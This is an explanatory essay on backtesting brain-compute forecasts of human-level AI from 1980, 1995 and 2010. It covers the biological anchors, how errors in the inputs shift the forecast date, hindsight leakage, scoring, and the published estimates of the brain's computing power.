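# Backtesting brain-compute forecasts of AI from 1980, 1995 and 2010

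## How a brain-compute forecast works

A brain-compute forecast predicts when human-level artificial intelligence will arrive by estimating how much computation a human brain performs, or how much it took to produce one, and extending the trend in the computing power that people can buy until it reaches that amount. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. The most detailed modern one is in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is close to human-level AI but not quite the same.

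### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. FLOP is a unit of computational work and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a unit of speed, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. Older writers counted "operations" or "calculations" per second. These units do not convert exactly to FLOP/s, but the estimates are rough enough that the difference seldom matters.

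Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and it depends on the choice of hardware. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) reports that the V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, reaches up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and that the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10^17. The V100 therefore provides about 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar and Fugaku about 4 × 10^8, a 25-fold difference between two machines of the same period.

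The doubling time is how long price-performance takes to double. In one data series in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, computation per dollar has grown tenfold roughly every five years since 1940, or doubled about every 18 months.

### The three anchors

An anchor is the biological quantity that the forecaster takes as the amount of computation AI will need.

The brain-speed anchor is the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reports in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec put it at 10^13. Carlsmith worked mainly from counts of the signals that pass between neurons and estimated a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge, though a better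 builder might need far fewer.

Brain speed alone doesn't give the compute needed to produce a mind, so the lifetime anchor multiplies it by the number of seconds a person takes to grow up. Cotra allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. That comes to 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^22 at Moravec's 10^13. A forecaster who uses this number unadjusted assumes that learning algorithms will be about as efficient as a child. Cotra did not believe this, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on something like a hundred human lifetimes of reading, and babies may inherit a good deal of what they need from evolution. She therefore set the median requirement under this anchor about a thousand times higher than the anchor itself, and gave the approach little weight.

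The evolution anchor is the total computation done by the nervous systems of our ancestors. Cotra multiplies 10^16 seconds (about 600 million years, the time since the first neurons) by 10^21 animals alive at any moment, and treats each animal as a nematode worm performing 10^4 FLOP/s. The product is 10^41 FLOP. Using worms is more reasonable than it sounds, because they are so numerous that their combined nervous systems compute about as much per second as those of all living humans.

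Yudkowsky instead uses a total of 10^43, though he admits in a footnote that he has forgotten the exact exponent. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, gives 10^45. With any of these figures, the forecaster assumes that human designers will search for intelligence no more efficiently than natural selection did. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of the report, calls that assumption very conservative. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020.

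She gave most of the weight in her forecast to estimates that start from brain speed and then apply scaling measurements from the neural networks of her day. Their medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Nobody in 1980 had such measurements, so only the three plain anchors can be used for earlier dates.

### The formula

Five quantities go in:

- A, the anchor, in FLOP/s for brain speed or in FLOP for a training total
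- P(t), price-performance in year t, in FLOP/s per dollar of hardware
- S(t), the dollars that somebody will spend on the machine in year t
- L, the run length: the number of seconds the machine works on the one job
- G(t), the gain from algorithmic progress, which is the factor by which better software has cut the computation needed since the starting year

Arrival falls in the first year t for which

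P(t) × S(t) × L ≥ A ÷ G(t)

In words, it is the first year in which price-performance times spending times run length reaches the anchor divided by the software gain. L drops out for the brain-speed anchor, because the comparison is between two speeds, and when the forecaster prices rented computing time, because a rental rate already gives FLOP per dollar. Moving G to the left-hand side gives effective compute, P × S × L × G, the form Tom Davidson uses in a later report for Coefficient Giving. Software, hardware price-performance and spending multiply together, so doubling any one of them has the same effect.

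If effective compute doubles at a constant rate, the wait has a simple form. Write E for effective compute today and D for its doubling time:

wait = D × log₂(A ÷ E)

The ratio A ÷ E is the gap, and the logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close it. When several terms grow at once, their doublings per year add up. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises Cotra's central assumptions as price-performance doubling every 2.5 years and algorithmic progress halving the compute requirement every two to three years. If the requirement halves every 2.5 years, effective compute doubles every 15 months on a constant budget.

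For example, at 2020 prices, a million dollars buys a hundred V100s, with a combined peak speed of 10^16 FLOP/s. Over a hundred days they perform about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. (That is close to the 10^23 that Cotra gives for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing program, which cost about $1 million to train.) A lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP is about twelve times larger, or three and a half doublings away. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and the budget and software stay fixed, a million dollars will buy that much computation in just under nine years, around 2029. If software improves at the same pace, the wait halves and the date moves to about 2024.

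With the evolution anchor of 10^41, the same calculation gives a gap of 60 doublings, or 150 years on hardware alone. Constant doubling is a poor assumption over such a long period. Cotra assumes that price-performance levels off by 2100 after improving by six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which would leave at least twelve of the eighteen orders in this gap to come from bigger budgets and better software.

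### What an error costs

One order of magnitude is log₂(10), or about 3.3 doublings. That gives a conversion rate between mistakes in the anchor and mistakes in the date:

| Doubling time | Years per order of magnitude | Four orders (Carlsmith's range for brain speed) | 21 orders (10^22 to 10^43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5.0 | 20 | 105 |
| 24 months | 6.6 | 27 | 140 |
| 30 months | 8.3 | 33 | 174 |
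| 48 months | 13.3 | 53 | 279 |

The last column compares a lifetime anchor built on Moravec's brain estimate with Yudkowsky's figure for evolution. Both can be described as "the computation that produced a human mind", but with an 18-month doubling time they give dates about a century apart. Errors within a single anchor matter much less. Misjudging brain speed by a factor of ten moves the date by five years, which is not much for a forecast made decades ahead. This tolerance for error is a large part of the method's appeal.

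How far an error in the compute estimate shifts the forecast depends on the doubling time. In Yudkowsky's essay, a character named after Moravec, whose lines Yudkowsky wrote, dismisses an error of three orders of magnitude as ten years of Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That implies a doubling every twelve months. The same error shifts the forecast by fifteen years if the doubling time is 18 months, and by twenty years if it is 24 months.

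A tenfold difference in the assumed hardware budget shifts a forecast by as many years as a tenfold difference in the estimate of the brain's compute. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec had the largest supercomputers in mind and Kurzweil a $1,000 computer. Fugaku cost about a million times as much as a $1,000 machine, so if compute per dollar doubles every 18 months, two forecasters who agree about the brain and about hardware trends can still differ by 30 years.

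An error in the growth rate has a different effect, because it changes the whole wait proportionally. A separate AI Impacts survey of graphics processors and similar chips found that price-performance improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every five years in the long historical series. At the slower rates, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 60 to 96 years to close instead of 30. Growth can also be faster than expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Twelve orders of magnitude take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual one. In forecasts based on brain estimates, an error in the growth rate usually matters much more than a tenfold error in the brain estimate.

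### Hardware parity and arrival

Hardware parity is the year in which a machine of a stated price matches the brain-speed anchor. Arrival is the year in which human-level AI exists. The arithmetic does not imply that these are the same year. In 2020, for example, ten V100s costing about $100,000 in total nominally matched the brain's speed on Carlsmith's preferred estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, and Fugaku exceeded it several hundred times over. Neither was human-level AI, and Carlsmith warned readers not to expect it soon on the basis of his estimates, since creating and training such a system is a substantial further challenge.

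A forecaster needs a further assumption to get from the date when hardware matches the brain's computing power to the date when AI arrives. The simplest is that the software will follow soon after the hardware, because engineers with a brain's worth of computing power will work out how to use it. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and Kurzweil both saw this gap and offered further arguments to close it, so it would be unfair to say they thought a fast enough computer would produce AI by itself.

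The lifetime and evolution anchors close part of the gap another way, by counting the computation needed to train a system, not just to run it. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so an estimate of training computation partly accounts for the difficulty of the software problem. Cotra's report relies on this approach, which improves on comparing computer and brain speeds.

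The forecast still assumes, as Karnofsky explains, that computing power is the bottleneck, so that transformative AI will probably follow once somebody can pay for the training run. He notes that this could be wrong because a developer also needs researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the system an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. That may be very hard to arrange for a task like scientific research.

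Human-level AI could also arrive before hardware parity, because the brain may use more computation than the job requires, as Carlsmith's bridge argument implies. The parity date is an upper bound on the arrival of human-level AI only if we assume the software will be ready by then.

### Running the method from the past

A backtest applies a forecasting method as of a past date, using only the information available then. To backtest a brain-compute forecast, one takes an estimate of the brain's compute, a hardware trend and a budget that somebody could have used in 1980, 1995 or 2010, calculates the date they imply for AI, and compares that date with what happened.

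People dispute whether such a test can be fair. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that forecasts of this type have failed each time people tried them, and that anyone who already knows which of many possible trends to pick can easily produce a good fit to the past. The essay is a dialogue with partly invented speakers. When the invented spokesman for Open Philanthropy has to explain how Cotra's model fits the past, Yudkowsky inserts a placeholder saying that he cannot predict the answer.

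Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacks assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. He has also argued, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is useful for setting limits on the date, not for naming the year. He and Yudkowsky would therefore judge the same backtest differently. If the method is supposed to name the year, it failed when a predicted year passed without human-level AI, but if it only sets limits, a backtest should check how wide they were and whether they have held.

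## Fixing the rules before running the test

A tester who can adjust the inputs after seeing the answer can get almost any date out of a brain-compute forecast. For example, allowing three anchors, four buyers, two ways of fitting the hardware trend, two assumptions about software and two about delay gives 96 runs from each starting year. If their dates fall evenly across a century, at least one will land within a year of the true date, so a single hit is very weak evidence for the method.

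Models with more parameters make this worse. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Changing one of them could move the date at which AI takes over programming from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters, partly because complex models are more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance features of past data.

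The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which the tester publishes the rules before calculating anything. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a pre-registered study, commissioned by Muehlhauser for Open Philanthropy, of how accurate old long-range forecasts were. Even that study used a slightly different set of documents from the one in its registered plan.

### The choices

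The brain-speed anchor suits 1980 and 1995 best, because people then expected AI to come from writing a program and running it on a fast enough computer. The lifetime anchor corrects an obvious omission by counting the computation needed for learning. The evolution anchor requires the least knowledge of how minds work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky allows that a huge evolutionary search might have been the easiest route to AI for someone with an unlimited computer but only the knowledge of 1960. He also thinks it was predictable that people would find a route needing less computation, which makes this anchor more useful as a ceiling than as a central estimate.

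The buyer matters almost as much. With an 18-month doubling time, going from a $1,000 machine to a $10 million one brings the date forward by 20 years. The $1,000 machine suits a forecaster who thinks AI will come from many people experimenting, since thousands of researchers can each have one. The $10 million machine is closer to what a well-funded laboratory could have to itself. The largest machine in the world gives the earliest date at which anybody could have run the program, but its owners bought it for other work and would have to give it up. Assuming a national project means guessing about politics as well as computers, though governments do sometimes spend enormous sums when they fear a rival will get there first. The tester also has to say which year's dollars these are, because US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1980 and 2020, enough to shift the date by about two and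 a half years.

Fitting the hardware trend over a long period reduces the effect of machines that were unusually cheap or expensive, while fitting it over a short period shows a change of pace sooner. The two AI Impacts series described earlier differ in pace by a factor of two or three, so the choice of period matters. A reasonable rule is to report two fits, one to all the data published by the test date and one to only the last ten years.

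Leaving out software improvement keeps a poorly measured number out of the calculation. Yudkowsky objects that knowledge of how to build AI only accumulates, so a forecast that ignores it will tend to overstate the hardware needed. But he is also suspicious of forecasts that include it. When his invented Open Philanthropy spokesman says that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which tunable parameter let the model produce an answer of thirty years. If hardware doubles every 18 months, also assuming that better software halves the compute needed every 2.5 years cuts a 30-year wait to about 19. That halving rate comes from 2020, though, so in a run from 1980 it can only show how sensitive the forecast date is to software improvement.

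The last choice is the delay between hardware parity and the arrival of AI. Zero is the simplest value, but a positive delay is more realistic because programmers need time with the machine. Yudkowsky suggests that Moravec could fairly have argued for a short delay because human engineers would probably need at most one or two orders of magnitude more computation than the brain uses. At an 18-month doubling time, two orders of magnitude take about ten years. The delay is also the easiest choice to manipulate, since a tester can rescue any failed date by adding years. Testing two values, zero and ten years, is enough.

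The main run should be the plainest one, which uses the brain-speed anchor, the full hardware trend, no software gain and no delay. It is closest to how Moravec and Kurzweil argued, and the other runs can check it. Moravec and Kurzweil chose buyers at opposite ends of the scale, so there is no natural default. The main run has to give four dates, one for each buyer.

### Hindsight leakage

Hindsight leakage occurs when a backtest uses facts or choices that depend on knowledge from after the test date. The simplest case is a number published after that date. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is carefully documented, but he published it in 2020, so none of the three runs can use it. Using it in the 1995 run in place of Moravec's 10^13 would make the forecast date ten years later, assuming an 18-month doubling time. Moravec's figure dates from 1988, so the 1980 run can't use it either. Checking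 publication dates catches this kind of mistake.

Using only data published by the forecast date does not stop a tester from picking the one trend that later held. Someone running the method from 2010 might fit the price of graphics chips, because companies now train AI on chips descended from them. Those prices were in print in 2010, but a forecaster that year had as much reason to fit ordinary processors or supercomputers. Yudkowsky expects someone in 2040 to look back and claim that everything since 2020 happened on trend, and he says nobody can know today which trend that person will choose.

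The lifetime anchor may let in hindsight in the same way. Anyone in 1980 could have multiplied brain speed by the length of a childhood, but they may not have thought to. Yudkowsky has an invented spokesman call it an obvious mistake to leave out training computation, and replies that it looks obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it, with little or no separate training. As late as 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine-learning contest, combined 107 models, because there was no standard way to get a better result by putting far more computation into one model. This is good evidence about what researchers expected, so a lifetime run from 1980 or 1995 should carry a warning about hindsight.

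Knowledge of the outcome can also leak into criticism of the forecasts. Anyone who knows that 2010 passed without human-level AI can easily say that the brain-speed anchor was always silly. Yudkowsky admits that he had the benefit of hindsight when he dismissed Moravec's estimate as useless for timing.

One sign of leakage is a backtest that is much more accurate than the forecasts people published in the same year from the same data. Another is a good fit that disappears when the tester swaps one choice for an equally reasonable one.

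Trying to avoid bias helps only a little. For its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. The group concedes that its existing views may have biased it anyway, and that one member saw the output of a simpler model before setting some of his numbers. Its three methods gave nearly the same date, which the group found somewhat encouraging. That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. By November the group estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, and under even its most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4%.

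### What counts as arrival

As of December 2026, people don't agree on when human-level AI arrived or will arrive, so nobody can score these runs in the ordinary way. Part of the difficulty is that "human-level AI" is hard to define. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

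Forecasters still predict artificial general intelligence (AGI) without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such forecasts, looks at the annual *State of AI Report* by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them. The last prediction in his 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Inc. Russia reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, again without a definition.

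Three groups of forecasters do define what they are forecasting, and their dates can stand in for the missing outcome:

- 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.
- 2035. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks when somebody will announce a single software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. In a Turing test, judges try to tell the machine from a person by conversation. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 has an estimate of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters. The prediction market Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* uses the same criteria and has an expected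 year of 2036.
- 2050. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave this as its median. As Lee reports the definition, the AI must beat experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, or at least without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Brain-compute forecasts implicitly assume the same. If governments or companies did pause development, a later arrival than predicted would be only weak evidence against either kind of forecast.

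Lifland and colleagues also expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather do without its human researchers than without the AI. That milestone is narrower than human-level AI, so it shouldn't serve as the outcome. The 2027 date is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply. OpenAI's data cover only June to October, but they are a reason to keep the later dates in the test.

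The tester should also freeze the three dates, because forecasters revise them quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

A run that gives 2010 can be judged without a stand-in for the actual date, because all of these forecasters still place their milestones in the future. Such a run is at least 16 years too early.

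### Keeping score

The error in years is the forecast date minus the outcome date. A hypothetical 1995 run that gives 2020 would be 8, 15 or 30 years too early if the outcome date were 2028, 2035 or 2050.

The error in years doesn't account for how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait corrects for that. The 1995 run predicted a wait of 25 years, while the three candidate dates imply 33, 40 and 55, so its ratios are 0.76, 0.63 and 0.45. A 2010 run that also predicted 2020 would have the same eight-year error against 2028, but its ratio would be 10/18, or 0.56. The ratio is also a better measure of a mistake about the growth rate, because such a mistake scales the whole wait.

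Some forecasters give a probability for each year instead of one date. The natural score is the probability they gave to the year in which the event happened, usually as a logarithm. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Muehlhauser found that some studies of long-range forecasts lacked such a rule, and that most old forecasts had no stated confidence.

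The tester will therefore have to supply a spread for the early runs and also fix its width in advance. The least arbitrary way to set the width is to convert the disagreement among the brain-compute estimates published at the time into years.

Because Karnofsky sees the method as setting limits, the tester also needs to check whether the outcome falls inside the forecast's range. Suppose the 1995 forecaster sees about a two-in-three chance that the true wait is within a factor of 1.5 of 25 years, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle 80% of the forecast then runs from 2010 to 2037, which includes 2028 and 2035 but not 2050. With a factor of two, it runs from 2005 to 2056 and includes all three. A wide enough range will contain any answer, so the tester also has to report the width.

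### Rivals to beat

A forecast's score means little unless it can be compared with the score of a simpler method on the same question. Muehlhauser suggests comparing old forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a straight extrapolation of the earlier trend, though he found that these were often unavailable. He also describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", meaning random guesses among the possible answers.

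The easiest rival forecast is that AI will arrive in thirty years, which the writer Charles Platt said AI forecasts always predict. From the three starting years, it gives 2010, 2025 and 2040.

The second rival is a constant yearly chance of arrival. The tester can set the rate without hindsight by using Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of success on the next try after n failures is 1/(n + 2). If each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a research field, counts as one failed try, the yearly chance is 1/26 in 1980, 1/41 in 1995 and 1/56 in 2010. If each rate then stays fixed, the median arrival dates are about 1998, 2023 and 2048.

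This table compares the made-up 1995 forecasts with the constant chance. The first three columns give the probability that each forecast assigned to that exact year, and the last gives the probability that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2026.

| Forecast made in 1995 | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 | Not by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2020, factor of 1.5 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 30% |
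| Median 2020, factor of 2 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 38% |
| Constant chance of 1/41 a year | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 47% |

The confident forecast wins if AI arrives in 2028, but it loses to a rule that uses no information about computers if AI arrives in 2050. That rule comes first in the only column whose outcome is already known.

Running the method from three different years also lets us compare the dates it forecasts. A forecast of "thirty years from now" moves a year later with every year that passes, but a method that tracks something real should give much the same date whenever anybody runs it. Yudkowsky's invented spokesman claims that Cotra's method would have pointed to about 2050 from earlier years as well.

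The drift in the forecast date is the date from the 2010 run minus the date from the 1980 run, divided by thirty. Zero means the date did not change, and one means it moved a year later for every year that passed, as a forecast of "thirty years from now" does. A stable date is useful only if its error is also small, since a forecaster who said 2100 every year would also score zero.

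## Estimates of the brain's computing power in print by 1980, 1995 and 2010

Nobody has measured how many operations per second a human brain performs. Every published figure is the product of a few rough quantities, and most come from one of two methods. The retina method takes a job that both brains and computers do, works out how much computing it needs, and scales up to the whole brain. The job is usually that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A synapse count estimates how many signals cross the junctions between neurons, called synapses, each second and treats each signal as one or a few operations. Synapse counts usually come out a hundred or more times higher than retina estimates, which is enough to move a forecast by a decade.

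### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is a good place to start because neuroscientists know roughly what it does, and robot-vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the fullest version of the calculation:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports whether one small patch of the image contains an edge or some movement, so one image takes a million detections.
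2. The retina processes about ten images a second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
4. Multiplying these gives 10^9 instructions per second for the retina.
5. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina by volume, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

The first four steps rest on thirty years of work in computer vision, including Moravec's own. The fifth, which scales from the retina to the brain by volume, has much weaker support. By his figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's computing power by only 1,000 and give 10^12. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This choice raises the estimate by two orders of magnitude, which equals ten years of progress if hardware performance doubles every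 18 months.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did the work of a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain applied its power to chess with about one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the two evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a third or a thousandth would have been just as plausible. Those values would put the brain at 10^13 or 3 × 10^15 instructions per second.

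Moravec's estimate rose each time he published it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls putting the brain at about 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s, 10^13 in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and 10^14 in the late 1990s. The last increase came entirely from scaling up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count. The 1988 figure is harder to reproduce. He says he scaled by neuron count, but getting from 10^9 for the retina to 10^13 for the brain that way takes 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina has, or about a trillion.

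Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) attributes the 10^14 figure to the 1988 book. But Moravec recalls that the book gave 10^13, and his later paper *The Universal Robot* also gives that figure for it. A 1995 backtest that used 10^14 would be using an estimate from 1998, and its forecast date would be five years too late.

The source for 1980 is an essay Moravec wrote at Stanford, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He revised it in 1978 as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, published as a magazine article in 1979. Here he estimated the computing power of only the visual system, in units of the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran about a million instructions per second.

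A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to an image of a million pixels. The eye handles ten images a second, and the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation. Moravec therefore assumed that the visual system carries out 10,000 of these operations every second, which would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then cut this to 100,000 machines because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. This puts the requirement for vision alone at 10^11 instructions per second, or 1.6 × 10^12 without the reduction.

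### Counting neurons and synapses

The earliest counts included only neurons. In a 1958 book that Carlsmith quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann assumed 10^10 neurons, each receiving about 14 impressions a second, which comes to 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second.

In his 1976 essay, Moravec checked his vision estimate with a different count. He measured a machine's computing power as the number of bits needed to specify its next state, divided by the time it takes to reach that state. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. By the same measure a PDP-10 had at most 10^7, so he concluded that the brain was about a million times as powerful, though the division gives four million. A million PDP-10s would execute 10^12 instructions per second, which agrees with the figure he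 remembered in 2004.

His count is an upper limit because it treats firing and silence as equally likely. A neuron that fires ten times a second is silent for 99 of every 100 milliseconds, and at that rate his formula gives only about 3 × 10^12 bits per second.

Later authors also multiplied by the number of synapses on each neuron. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, Kurzweil (1992) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. People usually cite this figure from his 1999 and 2005 books, but the column was published early enough to include in the 1995 run of the backtest.

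Three years earlier, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had made a similar estimate in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), multiplying 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10^16 synaptic operations a second. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave a higher estimate based on 100 billion neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. Carlsmith lists several more, including estimates by the chip designer Carver Mead in 1990 and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas in 1996.

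| Author | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations or bits per signal | Product | Figure the author gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | 1 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^17 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Mead | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^17 | 10^16 |

The estimates' synapse counts differ by a factor of a thousand and their firing rates by a factor of twenty. Kurzweil's and Merkle's totals are within a factor of two of each other only because Kurzweil assumes a tenth as many synapses and a firing rate twenty times as high. Mead's published total is a tenth of the product of his own inputs. As Carlsmith points out, these estimates all share one basic approach, so if that approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide, and their rough agreement is weak evidence.

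Merkle also tried a calculation that needs no count of synapses. The brain uses about 25 watts, and he allowed 10 of them for useful computing. From the electrical properties of nerve fibres, he worked out that moving an impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so ten watts is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 such steps a second. To convert steps into synapse operations, he needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in a tenth of a second, which leaves time for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses one after another, and he estimated that it travels about 100 millimetres while doing so. That gives one synapse per millimetre, and therefore at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second. He thought the bound was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Kurzweil's figure is ten times the bound and Bostrom's is fifty times, so by 1989 Merkle had already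 published a reason to doubt the largest synapse counts.

### Why the synapse counts come out higher

Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second, spread over 100 billion neurons, come to 1,000 per neuron. Kurzweil's inputs give 200,000, and Bostrom's give 2.5 million, which is 2,500 times Moravec's figure.

Applying Kurzweil's synapse count to the retina shows where the difference arises. With his inputs, the retina's 100 million neurons would perform 2 × 10^13 calculations per second. Moravec's programs did the same job, as far as he could tell, with 10^9. The synapse count is therefore 20,000 times too high for the only part of the brain where it could be checked, although retinal neurons are small and probably have fewer connections than Kurzweil's average. Moravec scaled up to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons, which raised his estimate by a factor of 100 and left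 a factor of 200 between his 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16.

One explanation is redundancy. Bostrom notes that large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, which means many signals repeat the same message. He expects the retina to be, if anything, less wasteful than the rest of the brain, since evolution has had a long time to optimise a task as basic as finding edges. This supports the lower number.

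But programmers can skip the redundant work only if they know what the neurons do together. Moravec acknowledges that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom worried that people might not be able to write such programs until they had built a working copy of a brain, in which case the first human-level AI would need nearer 10^17. Choosing between the methods therefore partly depends on predicting how well engineers will understand the brain when they build AI.

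The vision programs may also do less than the retina does. Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight than synapse counts, partly for this reason and partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. He notes that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells point to higher estimates, but he considers them weak evidence.

Assumed firing rates explain much of the remaining gap. Carlsmith thinks many published counts assume neurons fire too often. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 signals a second with Merkle's 10 lowers his total to 10^15, which is only ten times Moravec's 1998 figure and just under Merkle's energy bound. On a logarithmic scale, that closes more than half of the gap. A careful forecaster in 1995 could have made this correction from published sources, but anyone making it now knows it gives Carlsmith's preferred number, so it doesn't belong in the main run.

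### What each run can use

By 2010 forecasters could also draw on estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain in detail. Carlsmith's review covers the main ones. Kurzweil's 2005 book allowed up to 10^19 calculations per second for a simulation faithful enough to reproduce a particular personality. For merely matching the brain's abilities, the book estimated 10^14 by scaling up from models of hearing and 10^15 by scaling up from models of the cerebellum. A 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on copying brains into computers gave a separate figure for each level of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 for one that tracks single molecules.

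The table lists the estimates with the earliest run that can use each. Later runs can use it too.

| Year | Author | Estimate per second | Unit | Method | Usable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Von Neumann | 1.4 × 10^11 | bits | neurons × impressions | 1980 |
| 1976 | Moravec | 10^11 to 1.6 × 10^12 | instructions | visual system only | 1980 |
| 1976 | Moravec | 4 × 10^13 | bits | neurons × switching rate | 1980 |
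| 1988 | Moravec | 10^13 | operations | retina, scaled by neurons | 1995 |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10^12 to 10^14 | analog additions | retina, scaled by neurons | 1995 |
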